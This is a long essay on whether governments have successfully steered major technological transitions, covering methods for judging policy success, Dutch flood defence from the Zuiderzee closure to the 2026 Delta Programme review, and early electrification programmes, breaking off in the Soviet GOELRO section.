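# Has Deliberate Steering of a Major Technological Transition Ever Worked?

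## What steering means and how to tell whether it worked

Steering a technology means trying to change the speed, direction or effects of its adoption to meet a stated aim. Usually a state does the steering. A technological transition is the replacement of one technical basis of economic or social life by another over years or decades, as when factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. Governments have tried to steer such transitions many times since 1900. They have built the necessary facilities, paid firms to enter new industries, centrally planned whole economies and banned some technologies outright. Several are now trying to steer artificial intelligence. Economists and historians still disagree about how often these efforts worked, largely because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

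Much of what governments do about technology falls outside the definition. A state that funds research without preferring one line of work to another adds to knowledge but leaves the direction to others. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023) draw a similar line for industrial policy, meaning government action to change which industries an economy has, in pursuit of a stated goal. Such a policy involves a choice, "we promote X but not Y", whereas "horizontal" policies, such as keeping law and order, benefit everyone. The distinction is less clear in practice. A government that can afford only one port has to put it near either the copper mine or the steelworks, and either way it favours somebody. The decision counts as steering if officials made it deliberately, with an aim they declared.

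Cleaning up after a technology has spread is also different from steering it. Environmental regulators often pursue products that firms already sell at scale, and whose owners and workers are by then committed to keeping them, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to regulate exhaust. An exhaust limit becomes steering when governments make it stricter than any existing engine can meet, to force the development of a new kind of engine.

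Attempts at steering fall into five kinds:

- Building infrastructure. The state builds the works on which a technology or a way of life depends, as the Netherlands did when it dammed the Zuiderzee, an inlet of the North Sea.
- Catch-up. A government hurries domestic firms into technology that already works in another country. South Korea's push into steel, ships and chemicals in the 1970s is the usual example.
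- Choosing a direction at the frontier, where the frontier is the most advanced technology in existence and there is no model to copy. The American Moon programme did this.
- Restricting a technology by ban, limit or delay, as many countries have done with the cloning of human beings.
- Planning a whole economy, as the Soviet Union did from 1928.

Real programmes mix these kinds of steering, which differ in how much the people in charge have to know. A ministry copying foreign steelworks can visit a working plant, while one backing an untried reactor design has no working example to study. A planner who sets output for every industry has also given up the market prices that might have exposed a bad decision.

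### Four tests

Four questions separate a programme that worked from one that merely ended well:

1. Did it reach its stated aim?
2. Would the same thing have happened anyway?
3. Were the benefits worth the costs, and who bore them?
4. Could the people in charge correct their mistakes?

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, shows that a project can pass some of these tests and fail others. It passes the first because the two governments set out to build it and did, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It passes the second because private manufacturers would almost certainly not have built it without public money. It fails the third because only the two national airlines bought it, just 14 aircraft entered service, and taxpayers paid to develop a plane that few of them could afford to fly on.

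Juhász and colleagues make the same distinction in economists' terms. They point out that most studies measure "effectiveness", meaning whether a policy moved investment, exports or productivity. To succeed, a policy must also relieve a real market failure (a case where private profit is a poor guide to social benefit, for instance because rivals copy a firm's discoveries for free) without doing too much damage elsewhere. If the market failure is in pharmaceuticals and the government subsidises steel, steel investment will rise, but the policy will still have been a waste.

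On the fourth test, they are forgiving of failure itself, because a government that never backed a loser would be taking too few risks. They care more about whether it can stop supporting losers. The US Department of Energy's support helped the carmaker Tesla survive, but the department also backed Solyndra, a solar cell maker that collapsed. Its greater mistake was to keep supporting Solyndra long after it had become clear that the company would not be viable. To stop in time, officials need to set benchmarks in advance, monitor progress closely and have a procedure for reversing course.

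### Why the counterfactual is hard to know

The second test is the hardest to apply. It requires estimating the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy, and governments do not pick their targets at random. A policy will look better than it was when a minister who wants a success backs an industry that was about to grow anyway, and worse when a minister who wants to solve a problem backs an industry in difficulty.

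The second distortion can be severe enough to make an honest government look like a corrupt one. Juhász and colleagues show this with a small model in which an industry's growth, g, is

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is the growth the industry would have if markets worked perfectly, θ is the size of the market failure, s is the share of that failure which a subsidy offsets, and φα(s) is the cost of running the subsidy, which rises faster and faster as s grows. In an invented example, A is 10% a year and the cost is 5s² percentage points. For an industry with a small market failure (θ = 0.2), the best subsidy is s = 0.2, which raises growth from 8% to 8.2%. For one with a large failure (θ = 0.6), it is s = 0.6, which raises growth from 4% to 5.8%. Both subsidies helped, but an outsider who sees only subsidies and growth finds that the more heavily subsidised industry grew more slowly.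 A government that hands money to its friends produces the same pattern. Such correlations therefore can't distinguish a government that corrects market failures from one that rewards its friends, though economists long took them, including ones from Japan and South Korea, as evidence that industrial policy was useless or harmful.

The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Suppose thirty governments each back a national car industry and three succeed by luck alone. People will write books about those three. Debates over industrial policy often rely on selected examples, with supporters citing Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, and opponents citing Latin America, Concorde and Malaysia's Proton car. It is fairer to judge the whole portfolio. In Chile, four projects backed by the development body Fundación Chile, above all salmon farming, reportedly paid for all its others. Looking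 only at the salmon farms would overstate how good its judgement was, but simply counting failures might have led to its closure.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists' most common tool for estimating a counterfactual from historical data is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a similar group that it did not. Say a government targets one industry, whose output then grows from 100 to 180. Over the same years output in the other industries grows from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is

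(180 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 50

The method assumes that without the policy, the targeted industry would have gained 30, as the other industries did, and reached an output of 130. It therefore attributes the remaining 50 of the industry's gain of 80 to the policy. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 80 to the policy.

This works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. They can start at different sizes, but the assumption fails if officials chose the targeted industry because they expected it to grow faster. If that industry would have reached 160 anyway, the policy added only 20, but the method would still give an estimate of 50.

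*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out two further conditions. First, the policy must have no effect before it starts. If firms expand early because they expect a subsidy, the starting figure rises and the estimate misses part of the gain. Second, the policy must not affect the comparison group, a condition that a large industrial programme rarely meets. Suppose every industry would have reached 140 without the policy, but the favoured one drew engineers and credit away from the others, which reached only 130. The estimate is still 50, but the favoured industry gained only 40 and the others lost 10 each.

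Researchers cannot check the parallel assumption directly, because they cannot observe how the targeted industry would have developed without the policy. Instead, they usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. That helps, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence, and groups that moved together before the policy might not have kept doing so without it. For example, officials may have picked shipbuilding because they knew a foreign rival's yards were about to close, which the earlier figures would not show.

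How much this matters depends on how officials chose the targets. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, prove that a researcher who assumes nothing about the selection must assume that every unit would have changed by exactly the same amount without the policy, which is true of few industries. The more one knows about why officials chose as they did, the less one has to assume about everything else. They also tested difference-in-differences on the NSW, an American job-training programme for which a randomised experiment supplies a benchmark. The simple version of the method missed the experimental result by a large margin, and adjusting for participants' characteristics narrowed the gap.

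Some historians of industry avoid the selection problem by studying protection that was not meant to promote the industry it sheltered. Juhász has tested whether a young industry can grow behind a barrier by studying how the blockade against Britain during the Napoleonic Wars sheltered mechanised cotton spinning from British competition. Even if such a study gives strong evidence that protection can work, it gives weaker evidence that governments can use it, because it shows little about whether a ministry would choose the right industry to protect. An experiment with randomly assigned subsidies would have the same limitation. Critics could object to a good result because real subsidies follow lobbying, and supporters could object to a bad one because nobody proposed assigning subsidies at random.

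### Collingridge's dilemma

The fourth test, on correcting mistakes, draws heavily on the work of David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described the "dilemma of control". People could easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Cars fit the pattern. A city council in 1905 could easily have kept them out but had no good reason to. By the 1960s, scientists had traced the smog of Los Angeles to exhaust fumes, but the suburbs depended on driving.

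Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised choosing technologies that let people discover errors quickly and fix them cheaply. He listed the features of technologies that don't: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. Large units are often cheaper per unit of output once they run, so flexibility often costs more, and planners who fear shortages are tempted to give it up. He described a circular process in electricity supply. Planners assume generous growth in demand and build big power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look right.

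Genus and Stirling, who are broadly sympathetic to Collingridge, note that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain any influence over it. The dilemma is also false in its extreme form, in which control always comes too early or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* sorts several decades of experience by how much regulators knew and how much power they had. Regulators often did well with new machines that harm people in familiar ways, such as an engine that emits known pollutants. They also did well in civil aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but a limited number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. They struggled when the harm worked in a way nobody had known about, as when chemists found that the refrigerants called CFCs destroy the ozone layer. They also struggled where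 the risk depends mostly on how people use a technology, and where a single name covers many loosely related activities. The article puts artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology in that last group.

### Whether anyone can direct technology at all

Technological determinists hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Their critics, often called social constructivists, argue that laws, tastes and the interests of particular groups determine which designs get built and which survive. If strong determinism is right, no programme can pass the second test, because the transition would have happened anyway.

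Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, put the determinist case bluntly. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his co-authors infer that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and that a ban can delay but not stop a technology that offers a large and quick advantage. They accept that governments have held back nuclear energy, but attribute this to substitutes such as coal and gas. Many countries built nuclear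 weapons, which had no substitute.

Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, replies in *Technocalvinism* that this cannot be proved wrong, because any technology that people gave up can be described afterward as one that offered no decisive advantage. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. That early support does not show how much later cheap solar panels would have arrived without it, which is the second test again.

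Simultaneous invention is good evidence about when people invent things, but steering mostly concerns adoption, including how fast it happens and who gets hurt. Barnett and colleagues allow that states can delay a technology or regulate its use, and a delay of thirty years or a much lower death toll would count as a result under all four tests. Scale may also explain part of the disagreement. Anyone who studies a single design finds arguments and accidents that could have gone the other way. Over centuries, though, states that refuse a stronger technology fall behind in military and economic competition, and the survivors come to resemble one another. If so, steering should be easiest where a good substitute exists or rivals accept the same limits, and hardest where the first adopter gains an immediate advantage.

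## Dutch flood defence, 1901 to 2026

Two-thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding. For centuries farmers managed the problem themselves through water boards, which shared out the cost of dikes and grew into a layer of elected local government with its own taxes. In the twentieth century the national government took on works too large for any water board. It closed off the Zuiderzee, which reached deep into the middle of the country, and later most of the estuaries in the southwest. Bos and Zwaneveld (2017), in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, trace the economic analyses behind these works. They wrote for the CPB, the state's economic planning bureau, which produced or checked many of those analyses, so they have some interest in finding them useful.

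### Closing the Zuiderzee

Storms in the thirteenth century turned a lake into a sea inlet, the Zuiderzee, and the flood of 1287 killed about 50,000 people. Hendric Stevin proposed damming the inlet in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had the skill to do it. Steam pumps made the idea practical in the nineteenth century. The government still took no initiative, so in 1886 citizens and local authorities founded a society to promote the closure and hired a young engineer, Cornelis Lely. His plan of 1891 combined a dam across the inlet with four polders, areas that engineers enclose with dikes and pump dry. The polders would cover 232,000 hectares, compared with 18,000 for the Haarlemmermeer, a lake that the Dutch had drained by 1852.

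Lely then became the responsible minister and chaired the royal commission that examined his own plan. The commission asked for only small changes, but the cabinet fell before deciding anything. Seven years later he returned to office, cut the reclamation to two polders to limit the state's risk, and in 1901 put the project into a draft law with a table of costs and benefits.

Closing the sea would cost €27 million and draining the polders €17 million, in 1901 prices. The total was about two-thirds of the central government's annual budget. Bos and Zwaneveld put it at 5% of national income in one place and 6.3% of GDP in another. The closure figure included €2.1 million to compensate fishermen for their lost livelihoods. Lely counted savings of €10 million on drainage and €30 million on future land reclamation, which is cheaper behind a dam than behind high sea dikes. Rent from the two new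 polders would exceed their yearly cost by €0.5 million. He also listed greater safety, fresh water and easier shipping as benefits but gave no figures for them.

The 30 million counts only if the country would otherwise have drained the same land the expensive way. Without it, the yearly surplus of half a million is worth about 11 million at the 4.7% a year that the table implies for reclamation costs. Adding the drainage saving gives 21 million, while the closure cost 27 million. Safety and the other unpriced benefits would have had to be worth at least 6 million to cover the difference. That is plausible for a region with regular floods, but the table does not prove it.

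Lely's second cabinet fell too, and his successor had other priorities. He became minister for a third time in 1913. In 1916 a storm surge killed 51 people around the Zuiderzee, and the First World War made the Dutch worried about their food supply. Parliament passed the act in 1918, approving much the same project that governments had been putting off for a quarter of a century.

Critics continued to attack the project. In 1920 a former finance minister, van Gijn, wrote that it would lose 400 million euros, a figure that depended on his assuming 7% interest, a high rate for the time. Nobody was sure there was enough clay for the dam until engineers found large deposits of boulder clay in 1921. Builders began the main dam in 1927 and closed it in 1932. The saltwater inlet became a freshwater lake, the IJsselmeer.

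### What the Lorentz committee had to predict

People in Friesland, on the coast outside the planned dam, feared that it would turn back the tide and push storm floods higher against their dikes. Lely thought the effect would be small. To find out, the government appointed a committee under the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, a Nobel laureate with no experience of tides. The work took him eight years.

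The committee had to calculate tides and surges in a shallow sea whose shape the dam would change, so measurements of the existing sea were not enough. Meteorologists understood how wind moves deep oceans, and hydrologists understood how the bottom slows water in rivers, but calculations for the Wadden Sea, outside the dam, had to include both effects. Lorentz first worked out how the dam would affect the ordinary daily tide and then treated storm surges separately.

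Friction was the main obstacle. The drag of the seabed on moving water grows with the square of its speed, which makes the equations of the tide unmanageable by hand. Lorentz replaced it with a drag proportional to speed, chosen so that it would take the same energy out of the water over a full tide. If the current is u = U sin(ωt), where U is its peak speed, the two forms are

true drag = c|u|u  and  substitute drag = ru

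The energy lost per second is drag times speed. Averaged over a tide, the true drag removes 4cU³/3π and the substitute removes rU²/2. Setting them equal gives

r = (8/3π)cU ≈ 0.85cU

Although the substitute is wrong at almost every moment, it is right over the whole cycle, which is enough to calculate how high the tide will rise. Because r depends on U, the speed being calculated, the committee had to guess a speed, compute the tide and then correct the guess.

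Lorentz's team checked the method against new measurements in the Zuiderzee region and against tides in the Gulf of Suez and the Bristol Channel. They largely confirmed Lely's view that the extra danger was limited and confined to Friesland, and listed which Frisian dikes to raise and by how much. They also advised moving the dam, because its original line would have left a basin about a quarter of the tide's wavelength long, the length at which a basin resonates and the tide grows much larger.

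After 1932 the tide outside the dam rose by about as much as the committee had calculated. Its storm forecasts are harder to check, because no two storms are alike. The committee found the resonance problem while it could still be corrected by changing the dam's planned route. The government escaped Collingridge's dilemma by funding the study before it built the dam.

### The 1953 flood and the Delta Works

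The southwest had no such programme. From the 1930s Johan van Veen, a government engineer, warned that the dikes there were too low and in poor repair. He and his team drew up plans to shorten the coast by damming the estuaries. The Second World War intervened, and afterwards politicians put rebuilding the economy first.

On 1 February 1953 a storm coincided with a spring tide and broke the dikes in 67 places. The flood killed 1,836 people, covered about 150,000 hectares and caused damage worth some 5% of national income. It could have been far worse if a skipper had not steered his ship into a gap in a dike protecting the lowest and most crowded part of the country, where about 3 million people lived. Bos and Zwaneveld credit the Zuiderzee dam with preventing major damage in the north, though the surge was highest in the southwest.

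The government appointed a Delta Commission, which advised closing four of the six sea inlets and raising the dikes along the other two, which ships needed to reach Rotterdam and Antwerp. The economist Jan Tinbergen, director of the CPB, compared this plan with simply raising all the dikes. Bos and Zwaneveld give his 1954 figures in millions of euros:

| | Raising the dikes | Delta Works |
|---|---|---|
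| Total cost | 735 | 890 |
| Benefits he could price firmly (land, travel time, less salt damage, lower maintenance) | 35 | 240 |
| Tentative benefits (farm water, leisure) | 0 | 135 |
| Price left to pay for safety | 700 | 515 |

Tinbergen calculated that the Delta Works would cost more to build than the alternative, but less once he subtracted the side benefits. They still cost less without the tentative estimates, at 650 million against 700 million. He also considered them safer. To judge whether either plan was worthwhile, he compared the net cost with the material damage of the 1953 flood. The two were about equal, so preventing one such flood in the near future would pay for the works. He assumed that the economy would grow more slowly than the interest rate, which makes preventing a later flood worth less. From 1950 to 1980 it grew about 4% a year, roughly the interest rate he had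 used. The wealth behind the dams therefore grew about as fast as discounting reduced its value, so his argument also holds for a distant flood.

His table omitted the cost of damage to the estuaries, where dams would turn tidal salt water into still fresh water and destroy the life in it.

### How high should a dike be?

For centuries engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, plus a margin. The Delta Commission asked the mathematician David van Dantzig for a better rule. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he treated the height of a dike as an investment. Raising a dike costs money but lowers the chance of a flood, so the best height is where one more centimetre would cost as much as it saves in expected flood damage.

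He started with the chance of a flood. Records from Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, show that extreme high tides become rarer at a steady rate as their height increases. The chance p that the sea will exceed height h in a given year is

p(h) = c·e^(−αh)

where c and α are constants taken from the tide records. Van Dantzig's best estimate for Hook of Holland was h = 2.03 − 0.75 log p, with h in metres, so each extra 75 cm makes a flood ten times less likely. If the dikes now fail at height H₀ with yearly chance p₀, raising them by X metres cuts the chance to p₀e^(−αX).

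Next came the loss. He assumed that if the sea tops the dike, everything in the polder, worth V, is lost. The expected loss each year is the chance times V. To add up all future years, he divided by δ, the interest rate less the growth rate of wealth:

L = p₀Ve^(−αX)/δ

Building cost is simpler. Starting the work costs a fixed sum I₀, and each metre costs k:

I = I₀ + kX

The total I + L is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that the cost of the next metre equals the fall in expected loss:

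k = αp₀Ve^(−αX)/δ

Solving for X gives the best increase in height:

X = (1/α) · ln(αp₀V/δk)

Van Dantzig worked this out for Central Holland, the area that includes Amsterdam and Rotterdam, using the most pessimistic value he considered realistic for each constant. The existing dikes would fail at 4.25 m, with a yearly chance of 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. He took α = 2.6, δ = 2% and k = 42 million guilders. Goods worth 10 billion guilders lay behind the dikes, and he doubled this to 20 billion to allow for deaths and disruption. Then

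X = (1/2.6) · ln(235) = 2.10 m

and the dikes should reach 6.35 m. At that height the yearly chance of a flood is about 1 in 62,000, and the expected loss is about 323,000 guilders a year, or 16 million over all future years at 2%. One more centimetre would reduce that by 2.6%, or 420,000 guilders, which is exactly what a centimetre costs. At the old height, a centimetre would have saved nearly 100 million.

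His full version also allows for the dikes sinking relative to the sea, by up to a metre a century, and for repairs every 75 years. With his rounded inputs, this adds about 34 cm and gives 6.69 m, close to the 6.73 m he printed. He thought assuming the worst about everything at once was too pessimistic and took about 6.00 m as a reasonable figure.

The government adopted a lower standard, requiring the dikes of Central Holland to withstand a sea level of 5 m at Hook of Holland, which occurs once in 10,000 years. On van Dantzig's own line, the sea exceeds 6 m there about once in 200,000 years. The two heights are not quite comparable, because his is the level at which a dike breaks, whereas a dike that meets the standard must hold safely at 5 m and so would usually fail only at a somewhat higher level. He also assumed that any overtopping destroys everything, which overstates the likely loss.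 Even so, the standard looks less cautious than his calculation.

The formula is useful partly because its logarithm makes the result insensitive to quantities nobody can measure well. Doubling the value at risk adds only 27 cm to the best dike height. This mattered most for human life, for which Van Dantzig found no defensible price. Any sum people would ordinarily accept would have raised the dikes by barely a centimetre. The factor of two was close to arbitrary, and he wrote that the authorities, not scientists, should choose it. He also doubted whether an average over many possible floods was the right guide for a country that might suffer only one, and whether the interest rate of a particular year should determine the safety of later generations.

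The same algebra gives the best yearly flood chance: p = δk/αV. This chance should be smaller the more wealth a dike protects, and it does not depend on the state of the old dike. By this reasoning, the government set unequal standards of 1 in 10,000 for Central Holland and 1 in 4,000 for the less populous southwest.

### Corrections

The Delta Works progressed from small, simple structures to large, complicated ones. The first, a storm barrier on the Hollandse IJssel river, was ready in 1958. By the 1970s engineers were working on the largest, a solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Fishermen and environmentalists objected, and after an intense public debate the government replaced the dam with a row of steel gates. The gates stay open in normal weather and close in storms, so the tide, the shellfish and the salt marshes survived.

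A review fifty years after Tinbergen's analysis put the cost of the Delta Works at about €5 billion instead of the €1 billion he had expected, and Bos and Zwaneveld attribute most of the difference to the new design. They say Tinbergen should have compared three options, including the open barrier, and should have counted the environmental damage. A sea dam is the kind of work Collingridge thought hard to correct, but the Dutch could still change course because they had divided the programme into separate works and left the hardest until late.

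In 2005 the CPB economist Carel Eijgenraam corrected Van Dantzig's formula, which allowed for growing wealth but assumed that each repair would only bring the dike back to its original height. The flood chance would keep returning to the same level while the potential loss behind the dike grew. At 2% growth, wealth doubles in 35 years, so the optimal flood chance halves. On the Hook of Holland line, that means raising the dike another 23 cm every 35 years on top of the repairs. Eijgenraam's version showed both how far to raise a dike and when. Because each project has a fixed starting cost, it is cheaper to raise dikes in occasional large steps.

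Engineers also stopped assuming that higher dikes were always the answer. In 1995 the rivers came close to flooding, and the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. The Room for the River programme, which CPB analysts assessed at about €2.2 billion, returned land to the rivers. A wider river carries the same flow at a lower level, so it threatens the dikes less. Analysts compared hundreds of smaller local projects by how far each would lower the water. They also recorded gains in recreation and in nature, which Lely had left out of his table.

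In 2008 a second Delta Commission advised making every flood standard ten times stricter, which would have cost about €11.5 billion. Economists and mathematicians then applied Eijgenraam's formula to each major dike ring (a closed line of dikes and high ground around an area), using new estimates of costs, damage and failure rates. They found that stricter standards were worth the cost in only three regions, and the government accepted this. Bos and Zwaneveld estimate that this saved €7.8 billion and cut expected damage and casualties by two-thirds.

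The saving is measured against an expert recommendation that parliament might have trimmed anyway, so the real saving may be smaller. Still, analysts overruled a prestigious commission with a method that anyone could check, and sent the money where it would protect the most people. Another study found that large pumps in the Zuiderzee dam would save about €1 billion compared with raising the dikes around the lake. Earlier analyses had not accounted for how much the safety of those dikes depends on the dam.

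### The reassessment of 2026

Since 2010 the Netherlands has managed floods, fresh water and adaptation to extreme weather through a national Delta Programme, headed by a Delta Commissioner. Under what Dutch planners call adaptive delta management, they make the decisions that are due, keep land and options free for later ones, and review the whole strategy every six years. The approach follows Collingridge's advice to choose options that can be changed later, but it means that nobody may build on the reserved land.

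In the second review, on 7 September 2026, Commissioner Co Verdaas told the cabinet that the present course could not continue. According to Deltaprogramma's official announcement, *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), he said the country would not manage "met techniek alleen" (with technology alone). He wants new pumps at IJmuiden and later on the Zuiderzee dam, wider rivers, and preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier, the pair of giant gates that has protected Rotterdam since 1997. He also said some farmland would turn salty and farmers there would have to work differently. Spending would have to rise from about 1% of GDP, just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), which cites the broadcaster NOS.

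The summer had strengthened his case. The Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years, and the government declared a water shortage. Half the country relies on the IJsselmeer for fresh water in dry periods, so this supply, a benefit Lely left unpriced, is one of the most valuable things the dam provides. Verdaas advised changing the lake's level in steps so that it can supply more water. Drought planning has gone less well than dike building. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the government's audit office, found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026) that nearly three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 ran late, and that the minister gave too little direction.

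The Delta Programme 2027, *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar* (roughly "from engineered to resilient"), came out on 15 September. It keeps three goals for 2050, according to Deltaprogramma (2026): basic flood protection for everyone behind the dikes, resilience to water shortage, and a country laid out to cope with the climate. It continues dike strengthening and sand replenishment on the coast, reserves space along all the large waters for future dikes, and calls for permanent funding of changes in land use. According to Deltaprogramma (2025), planners have also begun to prepare for decisions they cannot yet make, such as how to respond to extreme sea level rise.

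The cabinet gave priority to maintenance. Infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans wrote in a letter to parliament of 16 October that the steel and concrete of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s now needed renewal (*Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds*, 1848.nl, 2026). Kostić, a member of parliament, challenged him over the letter's decisions to move €567 million to repairing concrete structures and to end funding from 2033 for restoring the large waters (Karremans, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering*, 2026). The journalist Wim Eikelboom described the decision as emptying the fund for river and delta nature (*Karremans haalt pot geld leeg voor herstel rivier- en deltanatuur*, 2026).

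Two weeks later, opposition members complained in a budget debate that the cabinet had stopped many new projects to keep maintenance going (Dagblad010, *Karremans looft ingenieurs waterwerken, oppositie wil plannen*, 2026). Asked for more money, Karremans replied that the coalition agreement had already added billions. He also admitted that politicians of all parties, including his own, had contributed to the maintenance shortfall by repeatedly asking for new projects. The sluices in the Zuiderzee dam are among the structures at or near the end of their technical life.

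### A known hazard

One could fairly object that flood defence is not a technological transition. The Dutch had lived with floods for centuries, dikes are an old technology, and the purpose was to protect a way of life rather than replace one. This objection applies most strongly to the Delta Works. The Zuiderzee Works, however, changed the technical basis of life across a region. They ended a salt-water fishery and created farmland on the seabed and eventually a new province, whose capital, Lelystad, is named after Lely. Verdaas's review now calls for a "transitie" in how people farm and build.

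The hazard was also less familiar than it looks. Van Dantzig had to extrapolate from about fifty years of tide records to floods that might come once in many thousands of years, and no one had seen what a dam would do to the Wadden Sea. Still, the problem was unusually well suited to steering. Engineers could measure how often the sea reached a given height, the losses fell within one country, and no rival gained an advantage if the Dutch took eight years to study the problem. Anyone doing van Dantzig's calculation for AI could not assume that these conditions hold.

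The works did what their builders intended. The dams and dikes now hold back water that would have overtopped the old ones. This is better evidence than the absence of a major sea flood since 1953, because even on van Dantzig's pessimistic estimate for the old dikes of Central Holland, the chance of 73 years without a flood was about three in four. Some of the added protection would have come without the large schemes, since any Dutch government would have raised the dikes after the floods of 1916 and 1953. The state's distinctive contribution was to shorten the coast. No water board could have paid for that, and a private investor would have had no way to charge for the protection.

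Costs are harder to settle. Tinbergen calculated that the Delta Works were the cheaper way to provide safety, but they ended up costing about five times his estimate, partly because the public came to value the estuaries. Fishermen lost most from the Zuiderzee dam, though the draft law of 1901 had included money for them. The Dutch corrected their mistakes better than most builders of large works. They moved the Zuiderzee dam while it was still being planned, kept the Eastern Scheldt open and never drained the last of Lely's four polders. But they were slow to start, acting on Lely's plan only after the flood of 1916 and on van Veen's only after the flood of 1953.

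## Electrification programmes from 1920

Between 1880 and 1920, private firms and town councils brought electric light, trams and motors to the cities of Europe and North America. They rarely connected their systems to one another, and they ran few lines to farms. Over the next fifteen years, governments tried to fill these gaps in four ways.

| Programme | Aim | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
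| GOELRO, Soviet Russia, 1920 | Rebuild the economy around large power stations | State plan and state construction | Capacity target met about 1931, mostly in industrial regions |
| Central Electricity Board, Britain, 1926 | Cheaper power from one connected system | Public board that owned the main lines and directed other people's power stations | National grid by 1938 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), United States, 1933 | Develop a poor river basin | Federal corporation that built dams and sold cheap power | Lasting growth in factory jobs and a small national gain |
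| Rural Electrification Administration (REA), United States, 1935 | Bring power to farms | Cheap loans to farmers' cooperatives | Number of electrified farms doubled in five years |

Planners had to judge how much power people would buy, and where. The technology already worked in cities, so nobody had to solve a problem like the one Lorentz faced in the Wadden Sea.

### The Soviet plan

In 1920 GOELRO, the State Commission for the Electrification of Russia, spent ten months planning the recovery of a country ruined by war and revolution. Its chairman, the engineer and Bolshevik Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, presented the plan to the Eighth Congress of Soviets that December, using a map with light bulbs. According to Coopersmith's *The Electrification of Russia, 1880-1926* (1992), Moscow generated so little electricity that lighting the map blacked out parts of the city. Lenin told the delegates that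 communism was "Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country".

The plan listed 112 regional stations, each able to supply hundreds of square kilometres. The 30 highest-priority stations would add 1,750 megawatts (MW), roughly five times Russia's prewar capacity, in about ten years. Power took only 7% of the budget of 17.2 billion gold rubles, because the commission also planned the railways, mines and factories that would use it. The commission expected exports to cover 11 billion and foreign loans and concessions to cover the rest, but foreigners supplied far less than it had hoped.

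Local engineers doubted the plan's details. At a congress in October 1921, the rector of Saratov's polytechnic won applause for arguing that the plans for the three stations in his region rested on poor information. Krzhizhanovsky answered critics by sorting them into a "right" and a "left" opposition. Coopersmith considers this an effective way to discourage dissent because it made doubts about a power station look like disloyalty to the party.

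By the end of 1926 the state had about 164 MW of regional capacity, a tenth of the target. Famine, wrecked railways and a shortage of engineers had slowed the work. At a conference in 1924, managers of town power stations asked the government to finish the regional stations it had begun, but to repair the local stations before starting new regional ones. They argued that the local stations would repay the money sooner and build up customers for the big stations later. The government kept the money in regional stations. It also barred factories from building or enlarging their own plants, to preserve a market for the regional ones.

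The first five-year plan (1928–1932) brought more money, and regional capacity passed the 1,750 MW target during those years. *Манифест о намерениях* ("A manifesto of intentions"; Гвоздецкий and Будрейко, 2021) gives a regional capacity of 2,875 MW for 1931. The target was therefore met slightly late by the original ten-year horizon, though later accounts that allow the electrification plan ten to fifteen years count the same date as early.

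Historians also disagree about what the builders achieved. Coopersmith says they reached the target by building much larger stations in a few industrial areas and never completed the original list. The Kashira station grew from 12 MW in 1928 to 186 MW in 1932. The Russian historians say that the state built 40 stations, the 30 that GOELRO had planned and ten more.

The GOELRO target of 1,750 MW covered only regional power stations, while the 4,677 MW in place in 1932 was the capacity of all stations. Admirers of the plan often compare the two figures and claim that the state reached 2.7 times its target. Counting all stations, the Soviet Union had 1,905 MW in 1928, so it would have met the target barely two years after its regional stations had reached a tenth of it. Гвоздецкий and Будрейко use the 4,677 MW figure both ways, once for all stations and once for regional ones. They still reject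 the claim, because most of the increase came from the five-year plan, which had absorbed GOELRO by 1928. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the state fulfilled the GOELRO plan. This is too generous to the planners, who did set a number and a period, but it is a fair reason not to credit the plan with everything built by 1932.

Some of the building would have happened without the plan. Krzhizhanovsky had set out its main ideas in 1915, under the tsar, and work on several of its best-known stations began before the congress approved it. Coopersmith thinks any Russian government would have given electricity more attention after the First World War, though perhaps not made it the centre of policy. The Soviet state's own contribution was to concentrate money on large stations for heavy industry. The country generated 8.4 billion kilowatt-hours in 1930 and almost six times as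 much, 49 billion, ten years later, according to the encyclopedia article *Electricity Grid*.

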